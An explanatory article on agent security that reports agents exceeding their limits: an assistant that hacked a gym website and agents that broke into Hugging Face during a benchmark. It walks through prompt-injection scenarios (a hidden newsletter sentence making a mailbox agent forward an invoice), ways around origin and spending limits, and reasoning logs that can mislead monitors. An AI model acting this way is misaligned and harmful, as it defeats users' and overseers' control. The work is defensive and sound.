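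Agent Identity doesn't help in the newsletter example. The tool call that forwards the invoice would carry a valid certificate, the user would have consented to let the agent send mail, and the log would correctly name both the agent and the user. The platform can identify whose agent made the call, but it can't tell whether she asked the agent to forward the invoice.

On Google's platform for customers' agents, human confirmation has lagged behind agent identity. At the company's Next '26 conference, Hemrajani announced in *What's new in IAM* that Agent Identity was generally available for Agent Runtime, which hosts customers' agents, and in preview for the wider agent platform. Access policies that could require a person to approve sensitive actions were "coming soon".

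### Agents with several controllers

When a team shares an agent, Díaz and colleagues want it to have a distinct identity and clear rules about who may do what, so that one member can't see another's data or accidentally trigger an action that affects someone else. They also want users to know how a shared configuration or custom prompt would change the agent's behavior.

Models are badly prepared to serve several users at once because developers train them on conversations with a single user. When several people write to one agent, the software usually puts all their messages into the same user role with names attached. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models in this setting. In one scenario, a chief executive orders the agent to stop a project while an engineer asks it to continue. In another, the agent guards a salary database that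 only certain people may consult, and in a third it arranges a meeting. When instructions conflicted, the models often failed to follow the order of authority consistently, and they revealed more private information as conversations went on.

Yang and colleagues describe the agent as choosing the action *a* that maximizes Σ *wᵢUᵢ*(*a*), where *Uᵢ* is the benefit to user *i* and *wᵢ* is the weight given to that user's interests. Some actions are forbidden regardless of the sum, such as showing salaries to someone without permission. The experimenters set the weights in advance, outside the model. Díaz and colleagues offer no such weights, so a company that shares an agent must decide whose confirmation counts when two controllers disagree.

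Instructing a model to protect privacy is not enough. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents summarizing meetings with several participants leaked private information at a rate of roughly 40%, despite explicit privacy instructions. It is safer to give each person a separate session and memory and to fetch data with that person's permissions, because a model can't reveal data it never received. Actions that affect a colleague need further confirmation. If one team member tells the shared assistant to cancel a meeting that another member organized, the software should ask the organizer, because the requester's own confirmation offers little protection.

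### Agents that run while nobody watches

Confirmation also requires someone to be there to give it. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, the software ran each agent every 30 minutes by default to check whether anything needed attention. That schedule would produce 16 unattended runs over an eight-hour night, but the scheduled tasks often failed to start, and people initiated most of the agents' actions.

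If the mailbox assistant runs at six in the morning and reaches an action that needs approval, it can do one of three things. It can stop and wait, as Google's Gemini Spark does when a website in its remote browser asks for a sign-in. It can do everything short of the action, for example by saving replies as drafts. Or it can act within limits that the user set the evening before. Drafts suit email well because the user sees the text and the address before anything is sent, but they don't help with a train ticket that may sell out by nine. If the assistant waits, the user may come back to many approval requests for work she didn't watch, and she will be tempted to approve them all at once.

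### Do people read what they approve?

Willison calls this temptation "prompt fatigue". When software asks about everything, people click "yes" to everything. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default and 33.6% had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own care in such surveys, so the share who read requests carefully is probably lower. The researchers also cite a 93% approval rate for requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, since 93% of a good agent's requests might deserve approval.

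*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that only three of 16 AI agent users read permission prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 of the reports, users had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt gave them too little information, for example by showing a routine-looking command that ran a script whose contents they couldn't see.

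The best test so far comes from Yan, who had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Some of their approvals were still alarming. Twelve participants let the agent read private messages, and seven let it announce publicly that the user was traveling. Other approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty participants allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which a traveler might welcome. Excluding that call, participants approved about a third of the excessive actions. The figure could be higher in a real attack, because an attacker would try to make the action look ordinary.

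Asking users less often is the obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Willison likes the paper's spending rule because it means fewer prompts. Salerno and colleagues found some support for this approach, since 76.6% of their respondents look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. In Yan's study, one group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Its members saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had decided little in advance.

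This comparison is limited because Yan added people to the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, and because sessions of about 11 minutes can't reproduce habits that form over months. Still, it is evidence against the assumption that people who see fewer prompts will automatically read them better. A third group did better using a model that allowed the actions it classified as harmless and passed the rest to them. Its members saw ten prompts and blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, not far below the group that saw everything. However, the study did not test that model under attack.

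The interruptions probably bother people more than the lost time. The participants who approved everything spent about eight seconds on each prompt, so the 17 prompts in the afternoon above would take a little over two minutes. But one practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

Making approval prompts more informative should help more than only reducing their number. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Salerno and colleagues recommend making it clear whether an action is reversible and separating what the agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. Even a clear description of an action may not be enough, because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes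 a Forbidden Workflow* points out, the information needed to judge it may be elsewhere. For example, "Forward invoice to this address?" looks reasonable if the address resembles an accountant's, but much less so if the prompt adds that the agent has just read a newsletter from an unknown sender and that the user never mentioned the invoice.

Users can also approve a whole plan at once, as Chrome's users now do. This lets them judge the plan before the agent reads anything hostile on the sites it will visit. But approval protects them only if software then keeps the agent to the plan, because injected instructions take effect after the approval. Anthropic lets users of its browser agent approve actions manually, see fewer prompts while safety checks run in the background, or skip both approvals and automatic checks.

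The most promising response is to make narrow permissions easy to give. With the design tested in *Options, Not Clicks*, users granted permissions with a limited scope 46.3% of the time, 3.5 times more often than with an ordinary prompt. Some wrote their own limits, such as allowing email only to addresses at one company. With that limit, the software could refuse to send the invoice to an outsider even if the user wasn't paying attention.

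## The second principle, that agents' powers must be limited

Díaz and colleagues' second principle makes the builder responsible for limiting an agent's powers, which they define as the actions it can take and the resources it can reach. They want both to match the agent's purpose and the amount of risk its user will accept. An agent built for research, for example, should not be able to change financial accounts. A user can also set limits by hand, such as letting an agent send email only to addresses at one company.

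Ordinary least privilege is enough for a program with one job, because its permissions never need to change. A general assistant might write a short story at ten, clear out a full disk at eleven and pay a bill at noon, so it needs permission to write files, delete files and move money. If it keeps all three permissions all day, it can delete files while it writes the story.

Díaz and colleagues want the system to disable any capability the current request doesn't need, such as file deletion when the task is creative writing. If the agent reads a web page for the story and the page contains a hidden instruction to erase the user's documents, the model may still try to do so, but the tool call fails. The same limit also blocks deletions the agent attempts by mistake, without any attack.

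A fixed list of permissions can't do this for an agent with many jobs. *Sapien* (2026), a proposal for securing general-purpose agents, points out that sending money is appropriate when the user has asked for a refund to the person who paid her. Permanently blocking the payment tool would make that refund fail, but permanently allowing it would leave it available during the story.

Users also need different limits. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. That rule would be too strict for a customer of a specialist travel agency and too loose for someone who never wants an agent to share passport details.

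Least privilege still sets the upper limit on an agent's powers, as in SAIF 2.0, and Díaz and colleagues say that somebody must be able to define and enforce that limit. Developers can build part of it into the agent's credentials, for instance with an access token that lets the agent read a calendar but not edit it.

### Who may widen the limits, and who may withdraw them

If permissions change with each request, the agent can't be allowed to change them itself, because an attacker who hides an instruction to delete something in text the agent reads could also hide an instruction to grant the permission. Díaz and colleagues therefore say that agents must not raise their own privileges beyond what somebody has explicitly authorized in advance. The agent may ask for more, but a person, or software that the agent's reading can't influence, must decide.

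Users must also be able to inspect and revoke any authority they have delegated, and the paper's checklist extends this to the agent's memory and personalization features. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems for letting users set an agent's permissions and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two of the six allow this only between sessions, so users can't revoke a permission when they see a long task going wrong.

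They also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Most let users change their settings, with some bad exceptions. In Anthropic's Claude Cowork, users could not revoke the agent's access to a folder within the app, and old sessions kept their access when reopened. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser. The review did not include any Google products.

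Permissions that last for one task partly solve the problem of revocation because they expire when the task ends, but they are harder to inspect. A user can find a standing permission on a settings page, whereas an assistant that handles forty requests a day would work under forty sets of permissions, and hardly anyone would read them.

### A policy written for one task

Researchers at Google had already worked out a way to set permissions per request. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, presented a design called Conseca, and they thank Díaz and Kern for feedback on it. It divides the work between a model that writes the rules and ordinary code that applies them:

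1. The user types a request.
2. The software passes the request to a *policy generator*, a language model separate from the one that runs the agent. It adds the documentation for the agent's tools and some *trusted context*, which is information that the developer believes an attacker can't alter, such as the date and the user's name.
3. The generator writes a policy for this task alone. For each tool, the policy specifies whether the agent may use it, what conditions its inputs must meet, and why, in plain English.
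4. The agent starts work. Its own model sees everything, including untrusted content, and proposes an action.
5. Ordinary code compares the action with the policy. If it fits, the tool runs. If it doesn't, the agent receives the reason for the refusal and can try something else.

A hostile email can still hijack the agent's model in step 4, but by then a model that never saw the email has already written the policy. (CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design, shields the planning model instead.) Writing a policy is also a single, well-defined job, so the generator has less opportunity than the agent to stray from its task over many steps, as *Sapien* notes in defending the same approach.

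Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a user who wants to back up her important files. To judge every action well, a person would want to know what the files contain, what her job is, whether the work belongs to her or her employer, and where she keeps backups. The prototype's generator received much less information. It was given usernames, the date and time, email addresses and categories, and the names of files and folders, but not the files' contents.

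Slides from Tsai and Bagdasarian's conference talk show one of the resulting rules, which lets the delete command run only on the computer's folder for temporary files, because a backup may create temporary files and should clean them up. If the agent compresses her documents into an archive in that folder, emails her the archive and then deletes it, the rule allows the deletion. If a hidden instruction in one of the documents leads the agent to propose erasing the originals after the backup, the code blocks the deletion because the originals are outside the temporary folder. In the prototype, an agent whose commands kept failing gave up after ten attempts.

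The rule protects the files but can't separate the important ones from the rest, because importance depends on a file's contents. It also wouldn't stop the agent from emailing an employer's confidential drafts to a private account, unless the file names showed that they were confidential.

### How well the prototype worked

Tsai and Bagdasarian gave 20 tasks to an agent that ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro and used a Linux computer with ten fictional users. They ran each task five times under four policies. They also planted an email from an employee that told the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities.

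| Policy | Tasks completed, of 20 (average) | Stopped inappropriate forwarding? |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 14.0 | No |
| Everything allowed except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Every change blocked | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The unrestricted agent forwarded the messages even when the user had only asked it to sort her mail. Conseca allowed forwarding during only one task, "perform the tasks in urgent emails", where the user might have wanted it.

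With Conseca, the agent failed to take notes for an agenda and to summarize emails into a file, two of the 14 tasks that the unrestricted agent could do. The policy blocked a step that the task didn't strictly need, such as creating an empty file first, and the agent didn't find another way. The agent also failed both tasks under the rule against deletion, so Conseca's extra protection caused almost no further loss of function.

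The evidence for the security result is much weaker. It consists of one planted email and tasks the researchers wrote themselves, and they call the result preliminary. The model is also several generations old. A current agent would finish more of the tasks but would also attempt longer ones, and this experiment doesn't show whether a generated policy would fit those as well. Writing each policy also adds a delay that can last seconds.

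One published policy, generated for a request to answer urgent work emails, shows how a rule can go wrong. The stated reason for the rule is that the recipient must be on the work email list, but the rule only checks that the address contains "@work.com". It would accept an address that nobody at the company uses, or one at an outside domain whose name begins with "work.com". It also requires the word "urgent" in the subject line, so it would block a reply with the subject "Server down". Tsai and Bagdasarian leave it to experts, possibly automated ones, to check that each reason matches its rule, and they suggest a simpler language for writing the rules.

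*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that a hijacked agent could work out what the policy allows and then propose a series of actions that each look harmless but together cause harm. Tsai and Bagdasarian had already conceded this about Conseca, which checks each action separately and so could let an agent flood an inbox one email at a time. *Sapien* proposes *stateful* policies, which take account of what the agent has already done. Such a policy could let the agent write to someone only if that person had asked for a reply.

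The other objection is that Conseca assumes its policy generator is safe. Shielding the generator from untrusted content largely justifies that assumption, but the prototype treats file names as trusted. People save attachments under names that strangers chose, so untrusted text can still reach the generator. *Sapien* prevents this by showing its generator only the request and the tools' documentation, but the generator then has less information when it writes the rules.

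Google Cloud now uses Conseca's design in its platform for customers' agents, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*.

### Which websites the agent may touch

Access to websites is the most important permission for an agent in a browser. Browsers enforce a *same-origin policy*, which prevents a page from one origin (roughly, a web address up to the first single slash) from reading another origin's data. A shop's page therefore can't read the webmail open in the next tab. An agent can get around this separation because it works in a browser where the user is already signed in, and it can read in one tab and type in another.

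Chrome's system for limiting its agent's access is called Agent Origin Sets, which Parker described in December 2025. For each task, Chrome is meant to keep two lists of origins. The agent may read content from *read-only* origins, and on *read-writable* origins it may also click and type. Its planning model proposes the origins, and a *gating function* decides whether they are relevant to the task. The gating function never sees the content of web pages, so a page can't manipulate it. Chrome also withholds from the model any embedded content, such as an advertisement, whose origin is on neither list.

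Take a user who finds a lasagne recipe and asks the agent to put the ingredients in her basket at an online grocer. The recipe site belongs on the read-only list and the grocer on the read-writable one. If somebody has hidden instructions for agents in a comment under the recipe, the outcome depends on what they ask for:

| What the hidden comment asks for | Effect of the full design |
|---|---|
| Open her webmail and copy the latest message | The gating function should reject the webmail site as irrelevant to shopping |
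| Post her phone number under the recipe | Chrome blocks it, because the agent can't type on a read-only site |
| Open a page on the attacker's server, with her phone number in its address | Chrome blocks it, because the address isn't a known public one |
| Add an expensive bottle of wine to the basket | None, because the agent has to be able to fill the basket |
| Post her phone number in a public review on the grocer's site | None, because the agent may type there |

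A separate, deterministic check blocks the attacker's server by restricting the addresses the model generates to known, public ones. The decision about her webmail isn't deterministic, because a variant of the critic model that vets Chrome's actions judges whether a new site is relevant. This variant also vets the new site when a page redirects the browser by itself. Chrome, like Conseca, therefore has a shielded model choose the limits and software enforce them.

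The last two rows show the limits of restricting which sites an agent can act on. Once the agent may act on the grocer's site, it can do anything there that the user could, so other safeguards are needed. Chrome's agent will try to pause before a purchase, which gives the user a chance to notice the wine. The review is a harder case, because the agent will try to pause only if Chrome classifies the click on "submit" as consequential.

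As of December 2025, according to Parker, Chrome had implemented a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable set, and he gave no date for adding the other set. His wording doesn't make clear what happens to sites that the agent only needs to read. If Chrome puts every relevant site on the single list, the agent can type under the recipe. If Chrome leaves reading unrestricted, the agent can open the user's webmail, though it still can't type what it finds there into an unlisted site. Either way, the user gets less protection than the two lists would give her. Parker said that Google would adjust the system once it had seen how the limits affected people's tasks.

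### "Handle my inbox"

Conseca and Agent Origin Sets both rely on the user's request to determine what a task needs. "Put these ingredients in my basket" is specific enough for that. But if she says "handle my inbox", the task might include almost anything her email account can do, and some things it can't, such as paying a bill. The table lists six jobs that could come up in a morning's email, with a narrower permission for each.

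| Job | Permission it needs | Narrower version | What she loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a colleague | Send mail | Reply only to people already in the conversation | The agent can't bring in someone new |
| Send an invoice to her accountant | Forward mail | Forward only to saved contacts | New contacts have to wait for her |
| Clear out old messages | Delete mail | Move them to an archive | No storage space freed |
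| Accept a meeting | Edit the calendar | Accept provisionally | The organizer gets no firm answer |
| Pay a supplier | Move money | Prepare the payment | She has to approve it |
| Leave a mailing list | Open links from strangers | Mark the sender for her attention | She has to unsubscribe herself |

With all six narrower versions, the agent could still do a good deal of harm, such as forwarding an invoice to a saved contact whose account an attacker controls. But it couldn't pay anyone or send her files to an unknown address. So for an open-ended request, the best available policy is probably to allow most actions she can undo and strictly limit the rest.

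*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) observes that people delegate in casual, ambiguous language. An agent with no history of working for someone lacks the evidence to tell which tasks it is allowed to do, so it defaults to a broad and charitable reading. A single message can also contain several requests that deserve different answers. If a colleague asks to move a meeting and also asks for a copy of the salary list, the agent's permission to answer him about the meeting shouldn't extend to the salaries.

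Tsai and Bagdasarian list requests of this kind among their design's fundamental limitations. Their example is "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". The policy generator isn't allowed to read the email that contains the tasks. If it could, it would produce a better policy, but an attacker could then influence the rules through the email. Their experiment provides little evidence about such requests. The task closest to "handle my inbox" was to read unread work emails, answer the urgent ones and file them all. The agent failed at it even without restrictions, because it needed more than 100 commands.

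One way around this is to split the request. The agent first reads the mail with no power to change anything and gives the user a list of jobs. She ticks the ones she wants, and each becomes a separate request with its own narrow policy. An attacker could still get an item onto the list, but the user would see "send the March invoice to this address" before anything happened. This adds a step to a task she had hoped to hand over completely, and when busy she might tick every box.

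Other researchers try to predict the user's answers. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes Janus, a system that first applies her standing rules, then passes whatever they don't approve to an assistant, which can consult her. Another system, MiniScope, selects permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan. Planning ahead works better for shopping than for email, because the agent can't plan its replies until it has read the messages, and by then it may have read a hostile one.

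Limiting access to mailboxes can also be unpopular. In late November 2026 Google announced new controls on how AI assistants access Gmail and Google's other office applications. Business customers and developers complained that the controls could make agents harder to build, according to The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data*.

### Behavior that fits the context

When a request doesn't settle what a human assistant may do, the assistant relies on a sense of what is appropriate. Google Research's *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*, published on October 5, 2026, argues that agents need something similar. It draws on *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy as appropriate flow of information. As *Capable but Careless* (2026) summarizes the theory, every setting has norms about who may receive a piece of information,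 in what form and for what purpose, and breaking those norms violates privacy. Tsai and Bagdasarian's talk gave the example of an agent emailing a medical result. It is normal to send the result to the patient's doctor but not to her manager, although the agent uses the same tool and attachment for both.

The Google Research report came out of a workshop Google held in New York in November 2025, and its 66 authors include Nissenbaum. According to a detailed summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Google이 공개한 AI 에이전트 프라이버시와 보안의 51가지 이슈에 대한 워크숍 보고서* (2026), the report extends the theory from sharing information to actions of every kind. Its main design is a *contextual policy engine*, which checks each action before it happens and allows it, refuses it or asks the user. But the report is mostly a list of 51 open problems, with no new model or test results. It acknowledges a direct conflict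 with least privilege, because an agent becomes more useful as it gets more data and authority.

The report also qualifies the idea that an agent should never take instructions from what it reads. If a comment on a children's website asks visitors not to swear, an agent posting there should comply. On this view, an instruction should be judged by whether the resulting action suits the setting, not by where the instruction came from. This suits email better than a strict ban does, since a colleague's request to move a meeting is also an instruction from outside. But it is harder to implement, because software can check the origin of an instruction far more easily than it can judge whether an action is appropriate.

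Current agents are bad at deciding what information to share. *PiSAs* (2026) tested agents that are used by several people and pass information between them to get work done. No arrangement it tested achieved acceptable privacy, even though all the users cooperated and nobody attacked the system. Separating the agents' data or memory only moved the violations elsewhere. So giving each person a separate memory is sensible, but it won't be enough when the agent's job is to exchange information.

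*AgentSCOPE* (2026) found that, across seven models, the vast majority of such violations occurred in intermediate steps rather than in the final answer. An agent looking for a free afternoon might, for instance, pass a user's whole medical calendar to a scheduling tool and then report only "Tuesday". Checking only the answer would miss this, which is a strong argument for limits on every tool call. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, reports that no one can yet write a privacy policy for an entire chain of such steps and guarantee that software will enforce it.

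The hardest cases in the Google Research report involve no attacker. In August 2026, an AI assistant in Australia hacked a gym's website to book its user into an exercise class. A month earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a benchmark task. Limiting which sites the assistant could visit would have done little to prevent the gym hack, because any sensible list of allowed sites would have included the gym's.

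The assistant was also doing what its user had asked. Díaz and colleagues tie an agent's permissions to its purpose and the user's current intent, and by that standard the booking was allowed. But it broke the norm that people don't break into a website to get a place in a class, which should have taken priority over the request. A policy generator could have ruled out the booking only if it had identified that norm and written it as a condition on a tool call. Bagdasarian (2025) had listed the underlying question as a future problem for the field: "How do we know what is appropriate and not?"

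## The third principle, that agents' actions and planning must be observable

Díaz and colleagues' third principle is that an agent's actions must be observable and auditable, and so must its planning "where feasible". Investigators need a record of what an assistant read and did to find out how it came to hack a gym's website. The logs should cover the inputs an agent receives, the tools it calls, the parameters it passes to them, the outputs it produces and, "ideally", its intermediate reasoning steps. For the forwarded invoice, that means the newsletter's text, the forwarding tool, the outside address and the attachment, the summary that omitted the forwarding, and any reasoning the model wrote before the call. Because the principle requires observable planning only "where feasible" and reasoning logs only "ideally", an agent that logs no reasoning can still satisfy it.

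### Labels for actions

The principle also requires that each action an agent could take be described in advance. The description must cover whether the action only reads data or also changes something, and whether it handles sensitive data.

Suppose a company wants the software to ask the user before any action that changes something, once the agent has read a stranger's text. The agent has five tools:

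| Tool | Effect | Private data? |
|---|---|---|
| `check_weather` | Only reads | No |
| `search_mail` | Only reads | Yes |
| `open_web_page` | Only reads | No |
| `archive_message` | Changes something | Yes |
| `process_invoice` | Changes something | Yes |

Without the last two columns, the software has only each tool's name and inputs, which may not show whether `process_invoice` copies the total into a summary or pays the supplier. The software could ask about all five tools, including the weather tool, or about none. The company could list the risky tools by name, but the list would be out of date once somebody added a sixth tool. A model could infer each tool's risk from its description, but then the rule would no longer be deterministic, and Díaz and colleagues warn that third-party tools may have deceptive descriptions. With labels, the rule fits in one line and also covers the sixth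 tool, provided that someone has labeled it honestly.

Two labels aren't quite enough for `open_web_page`, which changes nothing and holds nothing private but can leak data through a page's address. The rule needs a third label for tools that send anything outside. That would fit the scheme of Díaz and colleagues, who offer their two labels only as examples and also want descriptions of an action's "potential side effects".

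Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management* gives a rule that uses one of these labels. The rule covers tools that Google provides through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools, and blocks every tool that isn't labeled read-only. If someone forgets to label a tool, it is therefore blocked, which is much safer than leaving it open.

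In a Google Cloud example, a rule for an agent using BigQuery, the company's data warehouse, allows `get_dataset_info` and `list_datasets` but blocks `execute_sql`, which can modify data. The rule blocks `execute_sql` even for a harmless query, because the label applies to the whole tool. Rules of this type can also depend on a tool's name, the service behind it and the application making the request, but not on whether the data is sensitive. They don't cover MCP servers outside Google Cloud. According to Parker, Chrome similarly sorts its own agent's tool calls that don't involve websites into reading and writing, and checks that each call suits the task.

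### Three readers of the record

A user watching an agent needs a few plain lines she can follow as it works. In Chrome, the agent lists each step in a work log in the browser tab, and she can pause it, take over or stop it. This helps only while she is watching. Afterwards, she can check Chrome History. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) explains that Chrome labels the pages an agent opened in the background as the agent's own. The labels keep her from mistaking the agent's visits for hers, but a history entry identifies only the page, not what the agent did there. It could show that the agent opened her webmail but not that it forwarded an invoice.

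Administrators usually investigate after the fact, for example to find out who deleted a file, and Google Cloud's audit logs are meant for them. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* describes the logs' purpose as answering "Who did what, where, and when?" Google always records administrative changes, and customers can't turn this off. It records most reading and writing of data only if the customer turns that logging on. Customers must also turn on logging for data that agents read through Google's MCP tools, because those logs "can be quite large", according to Google Cloud's *audit logging*, and customers may have to pay for them.

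Google's platform always logs when an agent stores a memory, but it logs when the agent retrieves one only if the customer has turned on data logging. Under the default settings, an investigator could find out when an attacker planted a rule in an agent's memory, but not which later sessions the rule influenced.

A company with hundreds of agents produces more logs than anyone will read, so the third reader is software. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, reported in September that Google had opened a private preview of Agent Anomaly Detection. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers:

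1. Statistical checks and small machine-learning models scan all the traffic, pick out unusual sessions and set most of the rest aside.
2. A further analysis reasons over the flagged sessions, decides whether each is a threat and explains the verdict in plain language. Pogorelec reports that a language model does this part.
3. The deepest analysis examines individual tool calls, including their inputs and the agent's state at the time.

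Pogorelec gives the example of an inventory agent whose user asks to see 100 items at a time until the agent has listed the entire catalog. No call fails or breaks a policy, but the pattern is unusual. The language model then judges whether the user is checking stock or copying the catalog. Google Cloud gives each finding a severity level, recommended actions, and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

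The forwarded invoice would be harder to catch. A mailbox assistant forwards mail for good reasons all day, so one more message may look normal to the first layer, and the session might then never reach the language model. Google lists indirect prompt injection among the threats the system checks for. In December, *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills* (Pogorelec, 2026) described test results for a different threat, agents that generate needless text. In simulated legal reviews, a new detector raised the share of deliberately wasteful sessions that Google caught from 29% to 76%, with no additional false alarms on demanding but legitimate work. An injected email need not produce the high volume that makes a wasteful session stand out.

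### One attack, field by field

Suppose a company has built the mailbox assistant with Google's Agent Development Kit and scheduled it for six in the morning. Agent Development Kit's *Agent activity traces* lists the main fields that the kit records for each step. With invented times and token counts, the newsletter attack could leave this trace:

| Time | Recorded step | What it reveals | What stays hidden |
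|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00:01 | Agent starts: agent's name, conversation ID | Which agent ran, and in which conversation | What the user had asked for |
| 06:00:02 | Model runs: 2,100 tokens in, 30 out | The model wrote something short, probably a tool call | The prompt and the model's output |
| 06:00:04 | Tool runs: `read_message`, call ID | The agent opened an email | Who sent it, and what was in it |
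| 06:00:05 | Model runs: 3,600 tokens in, 45 out | The prompt grew by 1,500 tokens, mostly the email | The hidden sentence among them |
| 06:00:07 | Tool runs: `forward_message`, call ID, no error | The agent forwarded a message | The address, the attachment and the reason |
| 06:00:09 | Model runs: 3,700 tokens in, 160 out, normal finish | The agent wrote its answer and stopped | That the summary doesn't mention the forwarding |

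An investigator could tell from this that the agent forwarded something three seconds after opening an email, but not whether anyone should worry about it.

At its default level, the kit's ordinary log records the arguments of each tool call as well as the tool's name, according to Agent Development Kit's *Agent activity logging*. The fifth row therefore gains the most important facts, the outside address and the identity of the message. The company now knows where the invoice went and can warn the supplier, but it still doesn't know why the invoice went there.

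The explanation is in the newsletter's text, which the log includes only if the developer has turned on full message content. The user never saw the white sentence on its white background, but it is legible in the log. Even then, the log shows only the order of events. The sentence may not have caused the forwarding, because the user's request and the colleague's message also came before it. The investigator could test the suspicion by running the stored prompt many times with and without the sentence and comparing how often the model tries to forward the invoice. One run of each would be weak evidence, since a model can respond differently to the same prompt.

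### Late evidence and private data

The attack in the table took eight seconds, and a log can't recover the invoice. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection analyzes logs separately from the agent's work so as not to slow the agent down, and its detector for wasted text runs about two minutes behind the conversation, although PYMNTS's *Google Brings All Enterprise AI Agent Tools Under One Roof* reported when Google launched its agent platform in April that the system worked "in real time". A warning after two minutes would come too late for this invoice but might protect the next one if the company cut off the assistant's access to mail. Stopping the first message requires rules that run before the tool does, and logs can help a company prepare them. Google's Agent Gateway, which checks agents' network traffic, has an audit mode that records what a new rule would have blocked, as Google Cloud's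 *Govern your agents* explains, so a company can find a rule's mistakes before enforcing it.

A log complete enough to explain the attack also contains the user's mail. Díaz and colleagues require logging systems to protect the sensitive data they hold. For security, Google's Agent Development Kit leaves the text of prompts out of logs by default, and it advises developers to keep that setting in production unless they have suitable policies for handling the data. But Google's Agent Anomaly Detection works only on agents whose logs capture prompts and responses, so customers who want to use it must collect the text that the kit omits by default.

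As a compromise, Google Cloud's *Observability for AI agent developers* recommends storing prompts and responses in a separate storage bucket, because a company can delete a single conversation from a bucket but can't delete a single log entry. The company can then remove a user's mail at her request, although this also deletes the evidence of any attack in that conversation. Buckets also hold larger files. Google's logging service rejects entries over 256 KiB, so if a company kept prompts in ordinary log entries, an attacker might be able to keep a hostile document out of the record by padding it past that limit.

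Access to the logs also needs limits. Google requires a stronger permission for reading data logs than for reading administrative logs, but only in the default storage location. If a company moves the logs to a location of its own, anyone who can read logs there can read the data logs too.

### Whether the stated reasoning is the real one

Berschadski writes that Chrome's agent logs its "exact logic", but a work log isn't guaranteed to contain that. The model writes the log as it writes any other text, and may leave out whatever made the next tool call likely. The newsletter's hidden sentence could make the model more likely to forward the invoice while the log reads, "The user wants her invoices dealt with, so I'll send this one to her accountant." The attacker could even use the newsletter to instruct the model to write that line.

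Google Cloud calls the Agent Development Kit's logs and traces "the only reliable way" to inspect an agent's decisions and the tools it selects. That confidence is justified only for the tools, because ordinary software records which tool ran and with what inputs, even if the model's own account is wrong. The logs and traces contain no data on the model's internal activity, and Ye and colleagues found out what their models were responding to only by examining that activity.

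Díaz and colleagues are more careful, putting "thought process" in quotation marks. They want interfaces to show it alongside the data sources an agent consulted and the actions it intends to take, but they don't suggest a way to check whether the displayed reasoning is accurate. Automated monitoring also has this problem, because Agent Anomaly Detection examines agents' reasoning as well as their tool calls, and a plausible explanation might cause it to clear a hijacked session.

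Displayed reasoning can still expose an attack. If the log reads "the newsletter asks me to forward the invoice", the user can tell immediately that something is wrong. But the agent isn't necessarily safe if no such line appears, so the user should first check the address and attachment in the tool call.

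## Fixed rules outside the model

Díaz and colleagues describe two layers of defense, the first of which checks a tool call before the tool runs. When the model proposes an action, a policy engine intercepts it, compares it with predefined rules, and then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. A rule can depend on the action itself, such as whether it is irreversible or involves money, as well as on the context and earlier actions.

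Because the engine works outside the model, Díaz and colleagues expect it to limit the damage even when the model's reasoning has failed completely.

### Ten purchases at $99

The main example is a spending rule that asks the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500 and blocks anything larger. By implication, purchases under $100 go through without confirmation. The agent could not buy a $620 laptop even if the user asked for one.

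The rule checks only one amount, but someone has to decide how to calculate it. A $45 monthly subscription passes as a $45 purchase, although it costs $540 in the first year. Shipping and tax can raise a $95 order above $100 after the engine has approved it.

The gap is bigger if the engine judges each purchase separately. Ten purchases of $99 would total $990, nearly twice the limit, without the user ever being prompted. An attacker who controls what the model proposes could split a large order this way, and an agent that keeps trying after a refusal might do it without any attack. Conseca has the same weakness.

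The engine can close this gap by remembering what the agent has spent. If *S* is the day's spending so far and *p* is the price of the next purchase, the engine applies the two thresholds to *S* + *p* instead of *p*:

| Purchase | Verdict on *p* alone | *S* + *p* | Verdict on *S* + *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
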